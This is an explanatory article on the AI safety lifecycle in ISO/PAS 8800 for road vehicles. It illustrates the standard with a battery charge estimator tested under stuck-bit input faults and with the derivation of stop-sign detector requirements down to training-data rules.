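# The AI safety lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800 and how it derives safety requirements

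## What ISO/PAS 8800 is and how its lifecycle runs

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is an international specification for developing AI that can affect the safety of a road vehicle. Examples include neural networks that find stop signs in camera images or estimate a battery's remaining charge. The specification describes a lifecycle, an organised set of activities that runs from the first safety requirements to monitoring cars on the road. It also describes how developers can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

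ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies. Its subcommittee for electrical and electronic components in vehicles, ISO/TC 22/SC 32, prepared ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024 as a Publicly Available Specification (PAS). ISO uses this format to meet urgent market needs, based on the consensus of a working group or an outside organisation. A PAS can stand for at most six years, in this case until December 2030, after which ISO may turn it into an International Standard or withdraw it.

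ISO/PAS 8800 covers only safety-related systems in series-production vehicles, except mopeds, in which at least one electrical or electronic system uses AI. It excludes systems unique to special vehicles, such as controls for drivers with disabilities. For AI elements outside the car, such as a roadside detector whose output the car uses, it covers only their effect on the vehicle, not their development. Most of the guidance concerns machine learning, without going into any single method. In practice, the document applies if engineers could foreseeably assign a safety requirement to the AI, either because the AI performs the function or because it acts as a safeguard.

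### The two standards underneath

ISO/PAS 8800 tailors and extends two existing car safety standards. One of them, ISO 26262, deals with functional safety, the risk that an electrical or electronic system malfunctions, for example because a chip fails at random or a programmer has left a mistake in the code. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes the three scales on which engineers rate each hazardous event. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain), exposure from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability), and controllability from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). A table converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D, the highest. Unintended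 airbag deployment is an example of ASIL D, and a brake light failure is an example of ASIL B. Events that fall below ASIL A are labeled QM, for quality management, and carry no ASIL requirements.

Adding the three class numbers gives the rating in every cell of that table, although Abbaspour and colleagues do not give this shortcut. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower means QM. For example, a severe injury (S2) in an uncommon situation (E2) that drivers can normally control (C2) adds up to 6, so it is QM. Half of the 36 combinations are QM, and exactly one is ASIL D.

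ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns accidents that happen when nothing has broken. For example, a sensor may work exactly as built and still miss an obstacle in certain light. This is a functional insufficiency, a shortfall in specification or performance that can cause harm when a condition on the road triggers it. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse by drivers. A QM rating does not rule out these hazards, because it concerns only malfunctions. Abbaspour and colleagues wrote their paper to counter the habit of treating QM components as harmless.

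ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 do not fully cover AI. ISO 26262 provides little guidance on a network that runs without a fault but misreads a scene. ISO 21448 applies only where safety depends on situational awareness derived from sensors and processing algorithms, which excludes some AI. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance, which ISO/PAS 8800 does cover. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts clauses of ISO 26262 to address malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 to address insufficiencies, adding a causal model that traces an AI error to its root causes.

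ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard and risk analysis for the whole vehicle. ISO leaves that to the vehicle-level engineers, who follow ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or, for automated driving, ISO/TS 5083. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises this boundary because ISO/PAS 8800 presumes that someone has already broken the vehicle's acceptable risk down into error rates and other measurable targets for the AI. According to the paper, this has not been done for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself under set conditions and the driver takes over on request. The objection leaves the lifecycle itself intact, but it is serious, because AI developers who are given the wrong target could complete every later phase correctly and still build a system to that wrong target.

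ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on principles for an assurance argument, a structured case backed by evidence, which each project builds for itself. ISO chose not to write detailed requirements for the process or the product. It says that AI's uses in vehicles are too varied, and the state of the art changes too fast, to specify in detail what would make the risk low enough. Two suppliers can therefore follow the specification with quite different tests and thresholds, and each has to justify its own.

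### AI system, AI component, AI model

Before starting, a team has to know which parts of its product come under which standard. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), a case study from the Swedish research institute RISE, explains the division. An AI system is the part of a vehicle system that delivers an AI-based function. It contains one or more AI components, each of which is either an AI model or a step that prepares the model's input or processes its output. The AI model, for example a trained neural network with its weights, makes the inference. The encompassing system is the larger vehicle system that contains the AI system and is the source of its safety requirements.

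| Level | Example in a sign detector | Governing document |
|---|---|---|
| Encompassing system | The automated driving platform | ISO 26262 |
| AI system | The whole sign-detection function | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| AI component without a model | The step that evens out brightness in the image | ISO 26262 |
| AI model | The trained network | ISO/PAS 8800 |

Although the brightness filter belongs to the AI system, it is ordinary software, and assessors treat it as such. Functions that use complex sensors, such as cameras, lidar or radar, must also follow ISO 21448.

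### The phases in order

Clauses 7 to 15 describe the lifecycle. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a report for the British standards body BSI, lists the objectives and deliverables of four phases: requirements, design, data, and verification and validation. The fullest public summary of the other phases is Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026), an article by an engineer at Synopsys, which sells tools for this work.

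The project starts with safety management (Clause 7). The team receives safety requirements, validation targets and a description of what the AI system has to do, all from earlier work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It uses these to specify its own lifecycle, starting from ISO's reference lifecycle. The team's version sets out the activities it will carry out and the work products (documents or artefacts) that each will deliver.

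The team next starts the assurance argument (Clause 8), well before there is anything to test. It records the context in which the AI system will operate, the kinds of evidence needed, and how much it will rely on numerical targets versus qualitative reasoning. At this stage the argument is mostly a set of claims, and the later phases have to provide the evidence for them.

Starting the safety argument early is a change from usual practice. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), engineers traditionally built safety cases by hand, often as a final step, and sometimes drew the diagrams to document decisions they had already made. An argument written that late can use only the evidence that already exists. With a trained network, some evidence can be created only during development, so a gap can be permanent.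 In Hawkins's approach, developers log their reasons for choosing a model and a training method, and people outside the development team create the verification data. Images that developers have already used to tune a model can no longer serve as independent verification data. The lack of detailed requirements is another reason to start early, because a team without a checklist needs the argument to work out how much evidence is enough. Clause 8 therefore describes an activity that spans the whole life of the system, according to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025).

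The derivation of requirements (Clause 9) starts with the safety requirements that the vehicle engineers have allocated to the AI system and a first definition of the input space, the range of inputs the AI must handle. The team refines the allocated requirements into AI safety requirements, each traceable to an allocated requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a known cause of error. It also produces a more precise definition of the input space and a list of the AI system's known insufficiencies, with the part of the input space where each one occurs.

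In the choice of technology and architecture phase (Clause 10), developers distribute the AI safety requirements among the components. Hawkins reports that they must justify why the chosen kind of AI can meet those requirements and give an argument supporting the measures they take against remaining errors. They must also examine how the car's computer differs from the one they developed on, since a network can behave differently in the car. The phase produces the architecture, the development process and the implemented component, which is trained on one dataset and evaluated on another.

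Each dataset has its own lifecycle (Clause 11), which covers safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. This lifecycle takes the AI safety requirements as input and produces a specification of dataset requirements linked to them, along with evidence from each step and from the dataset's safety analysis. Clause 11 is the longest clause in the body of the document, judging by the page numbers in ISO's table of contents. This fits an observation in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* that the emphasis of safety work in machine learning moves from the implementation to the data and tooling.

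The inputs to verification and validation (Clause 12) are the built components and the requirements at both levels. Verification checks whether the AI system meets its AI safety requirements and whether it shows unintended behaviour. Validation checks whether the allocated safety requirements hold after the AI system is integrated into the encompassing system. An AI system can pass verification but fail validation if the team refined the allocated requirements badly into AI safety requirements. Testers start with the components that can run alone, then integrate the components step by step. Every test case has a pass/fail criterion. The testers deliver a verification report, the integrated AI system and a validation report.

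Safety analysis (Clause 13) covers the architecture and test results, using established methods such as fault tree analysis, which traces an unwanted event back to its possible causes. It identifies the causes of AI errors and measures against them, and often leads to new requirements. The clause comes after testing only in the numbering, because developers must already analyse the AI system's outputs during design.

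Operation (Clause 14) begins with planning before release. The team receives the assurance argument and, later, data from cars in the field, and periodically re-evaluates the argument. Ansys lists data drift among the things to monitor, because roads and traffic change while the training data stay the same. Clause 15, on confidence in tools, applies throughout the lifecycle. It covers the frameworks used to build and train models and the other software that supports the lifecycle, since a defect in a training library can spoil a model even when its data and design are sound. Ansys expects later standards, including ISO 22440, to consolidate this clause.

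### Going back, and going round again

ISO 26262 arranges development as a V-model. Engineers work down the left arm of the V from concept through requirements to detailed design, build at the bottom, and work up the right arm through tests, each of which checks the design level opposite. Chen and colleagues describe the lifecycle of ISO/PAS 8800 as an extension of this V. If engineers went through the V only once, the requirements would be final before design began, and testing would only confirm them. Conventional projects also loop back when a test fails, but their engineers can find many faults before running anything by inspecting the design and often the code.

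Skoglund and colleagues point out that most AI models are largely opaque, so nobody can tell by inspecting them whether they meet a safety requirement. Developers find out by training and testing the model. Until they have the results, a requirement at the top of the left arm is partly a guess about what the technology can do. ISO therefore plans for repetition, taking its iterative approach to risk reduction from ISO/IEC Guide 51.

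After a failed test, the team estimates the effect on safety and looks for the root cause, which determines the next step. If the training set had too few images of heavy rain, the team returns to the data. If the requirements omitted rain, the team returns to Clause 9, and the dataset requirements will then need to change too. If the model fails despite good data and clear requirements, it needs a different design or an added safeguard. Sometimes the fault is in the development process.

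Some shortfalls may remain after these steps. According to Hawkins, ISO requires the AI team to report to the developers of the encompassing system when the AI system does not fully conform to its AI safety requirements, or fulfils them only in a limited part of its input space. Skoglund and colleagues list likely reasons, including a lack of suitable data, poor generalization to new operating conditions, and too little evidence to show compliance. The vehicle engineers can then restrict the conditions in which the function may run, add a different type of sensor or algorithm, or add redundancy. Hawkins gives the example of a requirement renegotiated so that the system need only operate up to a certain level of fog. The AI team has to report shortfalls because, under the division of labour described earlier, it has not done the hazard analysis and cannot judge whether missing a few signs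 in fog is tolerable.

The lifecycle continues after sale. Field data may reveal a risk that testing missed, and the team must have a response ready. One response is to retrain the model, and ISO's table of contents lists retraining under the same heading as re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment. Abbaspour and colleagues confirm that a modified AI system needs fresh approval before it goes back into operation. This rule is sensible even for small updates, since retraining can change weights throughout a network, and a model that has learned new signs may have become worse at recognizing the old ones.

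It is harder to find out how many iterations a real project takes. Hawkins expects a full development to be highly iterative at every stage, but his example, the most detailed public account of these phases, goes through them only once. It therefore does not show the iteration that most distinguishes these phases from a single pass through the V-model.

### The revision under way

ISO already plans to revise ISO/PAS 8800. The Serbian national catalogue shows that ISO moved the document to stage 90.92 on February 10, 2026, which means "to be revised" in ISO's *International harmonized stage codes*. The 2024 edition remains published in the meantime. The catalogue also lists a preliminary ISO project, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2: General requirements*, at stage 00.98, the code for an abandoned proposal, from March 16, 2026. A companion Part 1 was also abandoned.

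ISO dropped the plan to issue the parts as Publicly Available Specifications but continued the revision, which the entry alone does not show. On March 3, thirteen days before the abandonment, ISO had received a proposal for a Part 2 on the same subject, without "PAS" in its number. On October 7, 2026, it registered two projects for full International Standards at stage 20.00, which places them in the subcommittee's work programme. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* covers definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* covers general requirements.

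Part 2 will contain the AI safety lifecycle, with requirements that apply to any AI technology and any application. Later parts can then refine these requirements for particular methods such as machine learning, which the 2024 edition covers in the same volume. In June 2026, the working group behind the specification also began two technical reports, one on planned use cases for ISO/PAS 8800 and one titled *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. The two new standards must still go through a working draft, a committee draft, a twelve-week ballot and usually a final eight-week ballot, so developers use the 2024 edition for now.

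## Why AI elements err: the case of a battery charge estimator

Clause 6.7 of ISO/PAS 8800 sets out the causal model that teams use to trace an AI error to its root cause. ISO also uses it to derive risk-reduction measures and safety requirements for the AI system. *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800* (Mickle and Nelson, 2025), a webinar on managing requirements, reports that ISO defines AI safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from AI errors caused by faults and functional insufficiencies. Only physical injury and damage to health count as harm, so the definition leaves out ethics and value alignment.

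### From root cause to hazard

The model is a chain of causes and effects. *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence Are Addressed in ISO/PAS* (2025), an article by the testing and certification company UL Solutions, illustrates it with a training dataset that lacks a class of animal. The root cause is a specification that left the animal out. The AI element never learns to recognise the animal, which is a functional insufficiency, but nobody notices as long as no such animal appears. An animal on the road is the triggering condition. The AI element then misses it or takes it for something else, which is the AI error. If the car fails to brake, the error becomes a vehicle-level hazard, a possible collision. The same error would be harmless if the animal stood behind a fence. Clause 6.7 also classifies errors by their impact on safety.

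Mickle and Nelson list three classes of root cause: problems with the data, such as a poor collection strategy; problems with the design, such as how developers optimised the model's parameters; and gaps in the requirements. The classes can overlap. In the animal example, the dataset is incomplete, but the people who collected it may have followed the specification exactly. Adding pictures of the animal would fix this model, but the next dataset built to the same specification would have the same gap.

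ISO 21448 divides functional insufficiencies more coarsely. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on analysing errors in automated driving, gives its two categories as insufficiencies of specification and performance insufficiencies. The finer division suits machine learning because a model's poor performance can come from its data or its design, and these need different repairs.

AI errors can also come from random hardware faults, such as a failed memory cell that changes one of a network's weights, and from classic systematic faults, such as programming mistakes. Hawkins reports that ISO requires teams to handle both under ISO 26262. A functional insufficiency is systematic too, since the same image will normally produce the same miss in every car that runs the same model. But engineers have to look for its cause in the requirements, the data or the design, because no part is broken and no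 line of code is faulty.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) presented a forerunner of this model while ISO was still writing the specification. It adapted an established model of how faults spread through computer systems. In Burton's version, limitations in the training data or the machine learning model's architecture cause insufficiencies, and certain inputs turn these into wrong outputs. A wrong output becomes a failure only if later processing steps do not catch or compensate for it. Engineers can therefore remove causes during design or stop errors during operation. Burton proposed that the coming standards, including ISO/PAS 8800, refer to a causal model of this kind.

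Burton also writes the safety requirement as a contract. For every input *i* that satisfies the assumptions *A*, the output of the system *M* must satisfy the guarantees *G*:

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Testers cannot check this for every possible input, so they estimate a failure rate, which is the fraction of test inputs satisfying *A* that violate *G*. One minus this rate must exceed the acceptance criterion. In an invented example, *G* might require a battery charge estimate to lie within five percentage points of the true charge. Four violations in 1,000 tests would give a success rate of 99.6%, too low for a criterion of 99.9%. Burton cautions that the test result only approximates the failure rate on the road, which depends on how often difficult inputs occur there, and nobody knows that exactly.

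### Generalization and robustness

According to Mickle and Nelson, Annex D of the specification lists generalization and robustness as separate safety-related properties of an AI system. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) describes ISO/PAS 8800's guidance on risks specific to machine learning as the most comprehensive among the standards it reviews. These risks include poor generalization and poor robustness, and the recommended measures include redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation (adding altered copies of existing training examples).

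A network generalizes well if it performs correctly on inputs from its intended domain that were not in its training data. It is robust if its output stays stable when something disturbs the input. Suppose a network that estimates battery charge was trained only on measurements taken at room temperature. It generalizes badly if it gives a wrong estimate on a freezing morning even though every sensor reads correctly. It lacks robustness if a small sensor error in the voltage reading makes its estimate wrong at room temperature.

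Poor generalization and poor robustness need different evidence. In an example analysis of a pedestrian detector, Burton traces poor generalization to causes such as an incomplete specification. He proposes a balanced training set as a remedy and the share of the operational design domain covered by the data as a metric. To find poor generalization, testers need new, correctly measured data from across that domain, labelled with the correct outputs. To test robustness, they can disturb existing inputs by known amounts and record how much the output changes. Burton describes measures of how much a single data point can be disturbed before a network's output becomes wrong.

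A good result on one property is therefore little evidence of a good result on the other. For example, a network that always estimated the charge at 50% would be perfectly stable under any disturbance, but its estimates would be useless. Some conditions test both properties at once. Fog, for instance, disturbs a camera image and may also be missing from the training data.

### Dividing the work between network and monitor

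Skoglund and colleagues apply the specification to a neural network that estimates a battery's state of charge, the remaining charge as a percentage of total capacity. A car cannot measure it directly. Conventional estimators add up the current flowing in and out, infer the charge from the voltage at rest, or use a model of the battery's electrochemistry. Estimation is difficult because batteries behave nonlinearly and in ways that vary with temperature, age and discharge rate. Neural networks have become popular because they can learn such relationships from data.

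If the network underestimates the battery's charge, the car may overcharge it, which can produce excessive heat, decompose the electrolyte and, in extreme cases, cause thermal runaway, in which the battery heats itself uncontrollably. Skoglund and colleagues closely associate underestimation with the most severe hazard in their study, gas from the battery entering the passenger compartment. They use only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 because the estimator has no cameras or other complex sensors.

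Their design pairs the network with a simple monitor that contains no AI, an arrangement engineers call a safety cage or safety envelope. The network estimates the charge from voltage, current and temperature. The monitor uses voltage and temperature and can block the estimate to prevent thermal runaway. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* includes this kind of supervision with constraints among its control measures for AI in any industry.

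The monitor makes safety requirements easier to allocate. Engineers can assign the strictest ones to it because it is simple enough to develop to a high safety integrity level under ISO 26262, while the network provides better performance in normal operation. But the network is free of safety requirements only if the monitor can intervene in all of its failure modes. A monitor may detect an overheating battery but not that a charge estimate of 40% should be 60%. The network has to meet its own safety requirements for errors that the monitor cannot catch.

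Burton's framework suggests a way to check this division. It uses diagnostic coverage, the share of errors that a safeguard detects during operation, calculated separately for each class of error. A monitor that caught every impossible reading but no plausible wrong one would have full coverage for one class and none for the other, a gap that an average over both would hide.

Skoglund and colleagues treat the whole estimator as a sensor to find out which requirements stay with the network. ISO 26262 lists typical sensor failures, in which a signal leaves its valid range, carries a constant offset, sticks at a value within the valid range, or oscillates. It also lists countermeasures, such as comparing redundant inputs or checking that readings are plausible. The researchers assign each countermeasure to the monitor or the network, leaving three AI concerns (AIC) with the network.

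| Concern | What an assessor examines | Sensor failures involved |
|---|---|---|
| AIC1 | Whether the system detects and manages abnormal behaviour of the network during operation | Signal stuck within its valid range, oscillation |
| AIC2 | Whether the network's output matches the expected output on test patterns | Signal stuck within its valid range, offset |
| AIC3 | Whether the system detects invalid sensor inputs and responds appropriately | Signal outside its valid range |

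Addressing these concerns requires the process in ISO/PAS 8800 and test methods suited to AI. Assessors must also examine whether the training data are representative and remain valid, since the data reflect only the conditions in which they were collected. Skoglund and colleagues therefore call for monitoring in service to check that the assumptions made during training still hold.

### One stuck bit at a time

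For AIC2, the researchers tested how an existing network responds to corrupted inputs. The network uses long short-term memory (LSTM), a design that carries information forward through a sequence of measurements, and bases each estimate on 300 consecutive measurements. Its training data covered only six mixed discharge cycles of one type of lithium-ion cell, and the researchers chose a configuration that performs well at 25°C.

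The software scales every input to between 0 and 1 and stores it as a 64-bit number. In each run, the researchers forced one bit of one input to stay at 0 or at 1 from the start of the discharge cycle. They did this for bits 3 to 64 of voltage, current and temperature, for a total of 372 combinations of bit, input and stuck value. They skipped the first two bits because a fault there could produce a number so large that the program raises an exception. They compared the estimates with those from clean data, using the absolute deviation of each estimate and the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared deviation) over the whole cycle.

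A fault that leaves bit 11 stuck at 1 can quadruple an input to the network. The format uses bit 1 for the sign, bits 2 to 12 for an exponent and the remaining bits for the significand, which holds the number's digits. The stored exponent is 1023 higher than the real one. The number 0.3 equals 1.2 × 2⁻², so its stored exponent is 1021, or 01111111101 in binary. Bit 11 is the second-to-last digit of this exponent and is worth 2. If it sticks at 1, the stored exponent rises to 1023, and the network receives 1.2 × 2⁰, or 1.2, instead of 0.3.

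The same fault leaves an input of 0.6 unchanged, because bit 11 of that number is already 1. The scaled voltage started close to its maximum and fell below 0.5 as the battery emptied, which is why a stuck bit 11 in the voltage began to cause large errors below about 44% charge. Testing only a nearly full battery would have missed the problem.

Voltage faults changed the estimates most, followed by current faults and then temperature faults. Faults in the exponent could cause large errors, while the effect of faults in the significand fell steeply towards its later bits. Bits stuck at 0 changed the temperature data more than the voltage or current data, because the scaled temperature stayed close to 1. Yet the estimates changed least when these faults were in the temperature data. Skoglund and colleagues suggest that the network gives its inputs different internal weights, which makes its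 behaviour hard to predict from the data alone. The network may have learned to rely little on temperature because it varied so little, but they did not test this.

The experiment is good evidence that this network is not robust to certain input faults. It also shows how the parts of the causal model interact. A stuck bit is a hardware fault, which ISO 26262 covers, but the network's strong reaction to it is a property of the trained model. Some of these faults should be easy to catch. A range check, as in AIC3, would reject the value of 1.2 in the worked example because it lies outside the permitted range of 0 to 1. A bit stuck at 0 can be harder to detect. If bit 11 sticks at 0, an input of 0.6 becomes 0.15, which is wrong but still within range.

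Both error measures ignore the direction of the deviation, although underestimation is the main danger. A fault that makes the battery seem 20 points emptier than it is therefore scores the same as one that makes it seem 20 points fuller. Both measures also use the network's own estimates from clean data as the baseline, so they show how far a fault moves an estimate but not any error the network makes without a fault. The researchers set no limit beyond which a deviation would count as unsafe, so the results cannot show whether the estimator meets a safety requirement.

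The experiment hardly tests generalization. It adds disturbances to familiar data but includes no cold weather, ageing cells or charging, even though overcharging is the danger. Skoglund and colleagues consider the results illustrative for charging too, because a low estimate at the end of a discharge carries over into the next charge. That is a reasonable argument for studying the fault, but it cannot replace measurements from charging batteries.

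The monitor was not part of the experiment, and its evaluation remains future work. The split of responsibilities between the AI side and the monitor is also less settled than it appears in the table. The researchers list signals stuck within their valid range among the concerns for the AI side, but after the experiment they rely on the monitor to detect stuck-at faults in the input data. It is unclear how well it could do so. Voltage faults caused the largest errors, followed by current faults. The monitor uses voltage and temperature but not current, and if it receives the same corrupted voltage signal as the network, a single stuck bit could cause errors in both.

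## From a vehicle requirement to training data: the case of a stop-sign detector

Skoglund and colleagues tested a battery network that already existed, whereas Hawkins starts with the number of stop signs that an automated car is allowed to miss. From that number he derives requirements for a neural network, and then for the images that will train it. The car is imaginary and the figures are examples, but the derivation is detailed enough for a reader to check most of its steps.

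### The rules of Clause 9

Under Clause 9, every AI safety requirement needs a traceable origin, such as an allocated requirement or a known cause of error. For example, a requirement to detect stop signs in time to brake comes from a vehicle requirement allocated to the detector, and a requirement to reject images from a damaged camera comes from camera damage, which is known to cause errors.

The team must also argue that it is reasonable to expect these requirements to achieve the allocated requirements or to prevent or mitigate insufficiencies. Besides the requirements, the phase delivers the refined input space definition and the list of known insufficiencies, which the team reports to the vehicle engineers.

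According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the specification recommends deriving the requirements from sources that include functional requirements, allocated safety requirements, the input space, safety properties, safety analyses, and insufficiencies that appear during operation. The last source is unavailable until the system is in use, so the first version of the requirements can never be final.

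### From missed signs to missed frames

In Hawkins's example, a pre-processing step evens out the light in each camera image and can reject unusable images. The network then draws a box around each object and classifies the type of sign. Another part of the car combines these results over time and with data from other sources to determine whether to brake.

Hawkins describes the input space semantically, in terms of roads, weather and other conditions, and syntactically, in terms of data formats such as image size and resolution. Both descriptions become more detailed as engineers learn what affects the network's output.

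A vehicle-level safety analysis, which is outside ISO/PAS 8800, sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing that number by the number of stop signs the car will pass in that distance gives the permissible chance of missing any one sign. Hawkins gives no figures for this step, but in an invented example, one permitted miss and 500 signs per 1,000 miles would give 0.2%.

The engineers then consider how many frames the car needs to confirm a sign, and how far away it must start braking. From these they derive Safety Requirement 1 (SR1), which requires the network to correctly detect stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of frames where a sign is within 80 metres. Hawkins states neither the frame rate nor the car's speed, so readers cannot recalculate the 95%.

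A bigger problem with SR1 is that a per-frame limit does not determine the chance of missing a sign. Suppose the car gets ten frames of a sign and the detector has a 5% chance of missing it in each. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing the sign in all ten frames is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If the errors always occur together, for example because a branch hides the sign in every frame, the chance is 5%. The detector satisfies SR1 in both cases, but in the second it would miss 25 times as many signs as the invented budget of 0.2% allows.

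Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows the kind of calculation that Hawkins omits. In Pai's example, a camera system warns pilots of no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis. The system is allowed to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. It examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6. Assuming that errors in different images are independent, Pai calculates that the network could miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images and still meet the requirement, and sets the limit at 10%. Under the same assumption, a 10% limit gives the system a chance of about 1 in 20,000 of failing to confirm the sign. If the network's errors always affected all 12 images together, the chance would be 1 in 10, which is 500 times the permitted rate.

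Pai acknowledges that successive video frames are correlated, but argues that engineers may assume independence when they set a requirement, though not when they verify it. This is defensible in Pai's example because the limit per sign remains a requirement, which testers must check on realistic image sequences. Hawkins mentions a limit per sign but carries forward only the limit per frame. A team could fix this by adding the limit per sign as a requirement and testing on whole approaches to signs. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate per sign is below 0.2%, the team would need about 1,500 independent approaches without a miss.

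SR2 limits false detections, which can make a car brake for no reason and cause a rear-end collision. Where there is no stop sign, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Hawkins evidently means that the network must be right in more than 99% of such frames, but the wording could also forbid only a false-detection rate above 99%. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) use the same example in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* but state clearly that the probability of a false detection must be below 1% in each frame.

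With a camera recording ten frames a second, even a 1% rate would allow a false detection every ten seconds on average, so the car cannot brake based on a single frame. Waiting for several frames helps against random errors, but the network may mistake an advertising board that resembles a stop sign for a real one in every frame.

SR3 requires the system to place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. If the system misplaces a sign, a car on a motorway could brake for a stop sign that applies only to vehicles leaving the motorway.

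### One score for three requirements

Developers need requirements they can measure on a network's output, so Hawkins translates SR1, SR2 and SR3 into a single performance requirement, MLR1. MLR1 requires the network to detect stop signs with a mean average precision of at least 0.90.

This metric combines precision, recall and box position. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the network reports. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that the predicted box and the true box share, divided by the total area they cover. For example, if a predicted box of 100 by 100 pixels is the right size but 20 pixels too far left, the IoU is 8,000/12,000, or 0.67. A detection counts as correct only if its IoU is above a chosen threshold, usually 0.5 according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021).

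A detector also gives each detection a confidence score. If developers accept less confident detections, recall rises but precision usually falls. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mean average precision is the mean of these areas across object classes.

Hawkins argues that a suitable limit on this score can represent an acceptable trade-off between the three safety requirements. Some invented examples show that a detector can pass MLR1 and still breach any one of them:

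- **SR1:** A detector finds 91% of stop signs, never reports a false one, and cannot find the other 9% at any confidence setting. Its average precision is 0.91, but SR1 requires it to find 95%.
- **SR2:** A test has 1,000 frames with a stop sign and 1,000 without. The detector finds 950 of the signs but also reports 50 in the empty frames, a false-detection rate of 5% instead of 1%. If the false reports are spread evenly over the confidence levels, average precision is 0.95 × 0.95, or just over 0.90.
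- **SR3:** A predicted box is 20% too narrow and 20% too short. Its IoU is 0.64, so it counts as correct. If the car judged distance by the sign's apparent size, a sign 80 metres away would seem to be 100 metres away.

Hawkins asks developers to validate MLR1 against SR3 by calculating distances from the video and showing that any IoU that violates the MLR1 score also violates SR3's 1.2-metre limit. This is the wrong way round, because safety depends on every breach of SR3 also being a breach of MLR1. The check would not reveal the 20-metre error.

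Averaging over classes could hide even more. A detector that was perfect on 42 types of sign but missed every stop sign would still average 0.98 over the 43 classes. MLR1 avoids this by applying only to stop signs. Paterson and colleagues write that a single value is rarely enough to define safe performance and that developers must consider several metrics. The simplest remedy is to keep the composite score for comparing models and test SR1, SR2 and SR3 separately.

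Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, set separate limits for a function that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. They start with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁸ per hour for the whole system. From this they derive a perception limit under which the error in the car's estimated sideways position may exceed 0.66 metres for at most 143 consecutive frames. The network must then have an accuracy of at least 0.889, a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995, and must meet a further limit on position error. Their template for component requirements includes the number of inputs, the permitted probability of failure and the confidence. Their calculation accounts for errors that persist from frame to frame.

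This method is better than a composite score because a reader can see which limit protects against which failure and find weak steps more easily. The calculation for persistent errors gives a required accuracy of 0.973, but Shahbeigi and colleagues choose 0.889, citing other safeguards and validation results that they do not quantify. This raises the permitted error rate from 2.7% to 11.1%. They also limit the mean squared position error to 0.66 metres, but squared error is measured in square metres. A value of 0.66 square metres would allow a typical error of 0.81 metres, which exceeds the intended limit. They leave dataset requirements to future work, so only Hawkins's example covers the data.

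### From requirements to images

MLR2 covers robustness. It requires the network to meet MLR1 across six features of the environment:

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign obscured | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

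Clause 11 requires the dataset to be linked to the AI safety requirements. Hawkins does this by treating five data requirements (DR) as an encoding of MLR1 and MLR2. The dataset contains about 52,000 images from German roads, covering 43 classes of sign, although the car will drive in the UK.

| Requirement | How the developers checked or met it |
|---|---|
| DR1: images represent those from the car's own camera | The camera differs, but its performance is comparable and the resolution identical |
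| DR2: all signs are ones found on UK roads | They removed images of signs that do not apply in the UK |
| DR3: each box contains the whole sign, including any hidden part | They trained the people who drew the boxes and checked random samples |
| DR4: every type of sign in the UK regulations has equally many samples | They merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and left out surplus speed signs |
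| DR5: samples cover each viable combination of the six features | They found too few images of heavy rain and added synthetic ones |

Some of these checks are weaker than the requirements. Hawkins explains that DR1 includes the camera's mounting position, but the report of the check mentions only performance and resolution. Removing German signs from the dataset does not add any British ones it lacks. Traffic in Germany also keeps to the other side of the road, so roadside signs tend to appear on the other side of the image. Such differences can greatly affect a detector's performance. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* describes a traffic-light detector whose average precision was 0.85 on one test set but 0.51 and 0.55 on two others.

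DR5 is the hardest requirement to meet. The six features have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 across 43 classes, which is more than the number of images. Not every combination is viable, but there are too few images even for stop signs alone. A balanced dataset of 52,000 images would contain about 1,200 stop signs, fewer than the 1,728 combinations, and the developers set aside a fifth of each class for internal testing. Measuring average precision would also take more than one image per combination.

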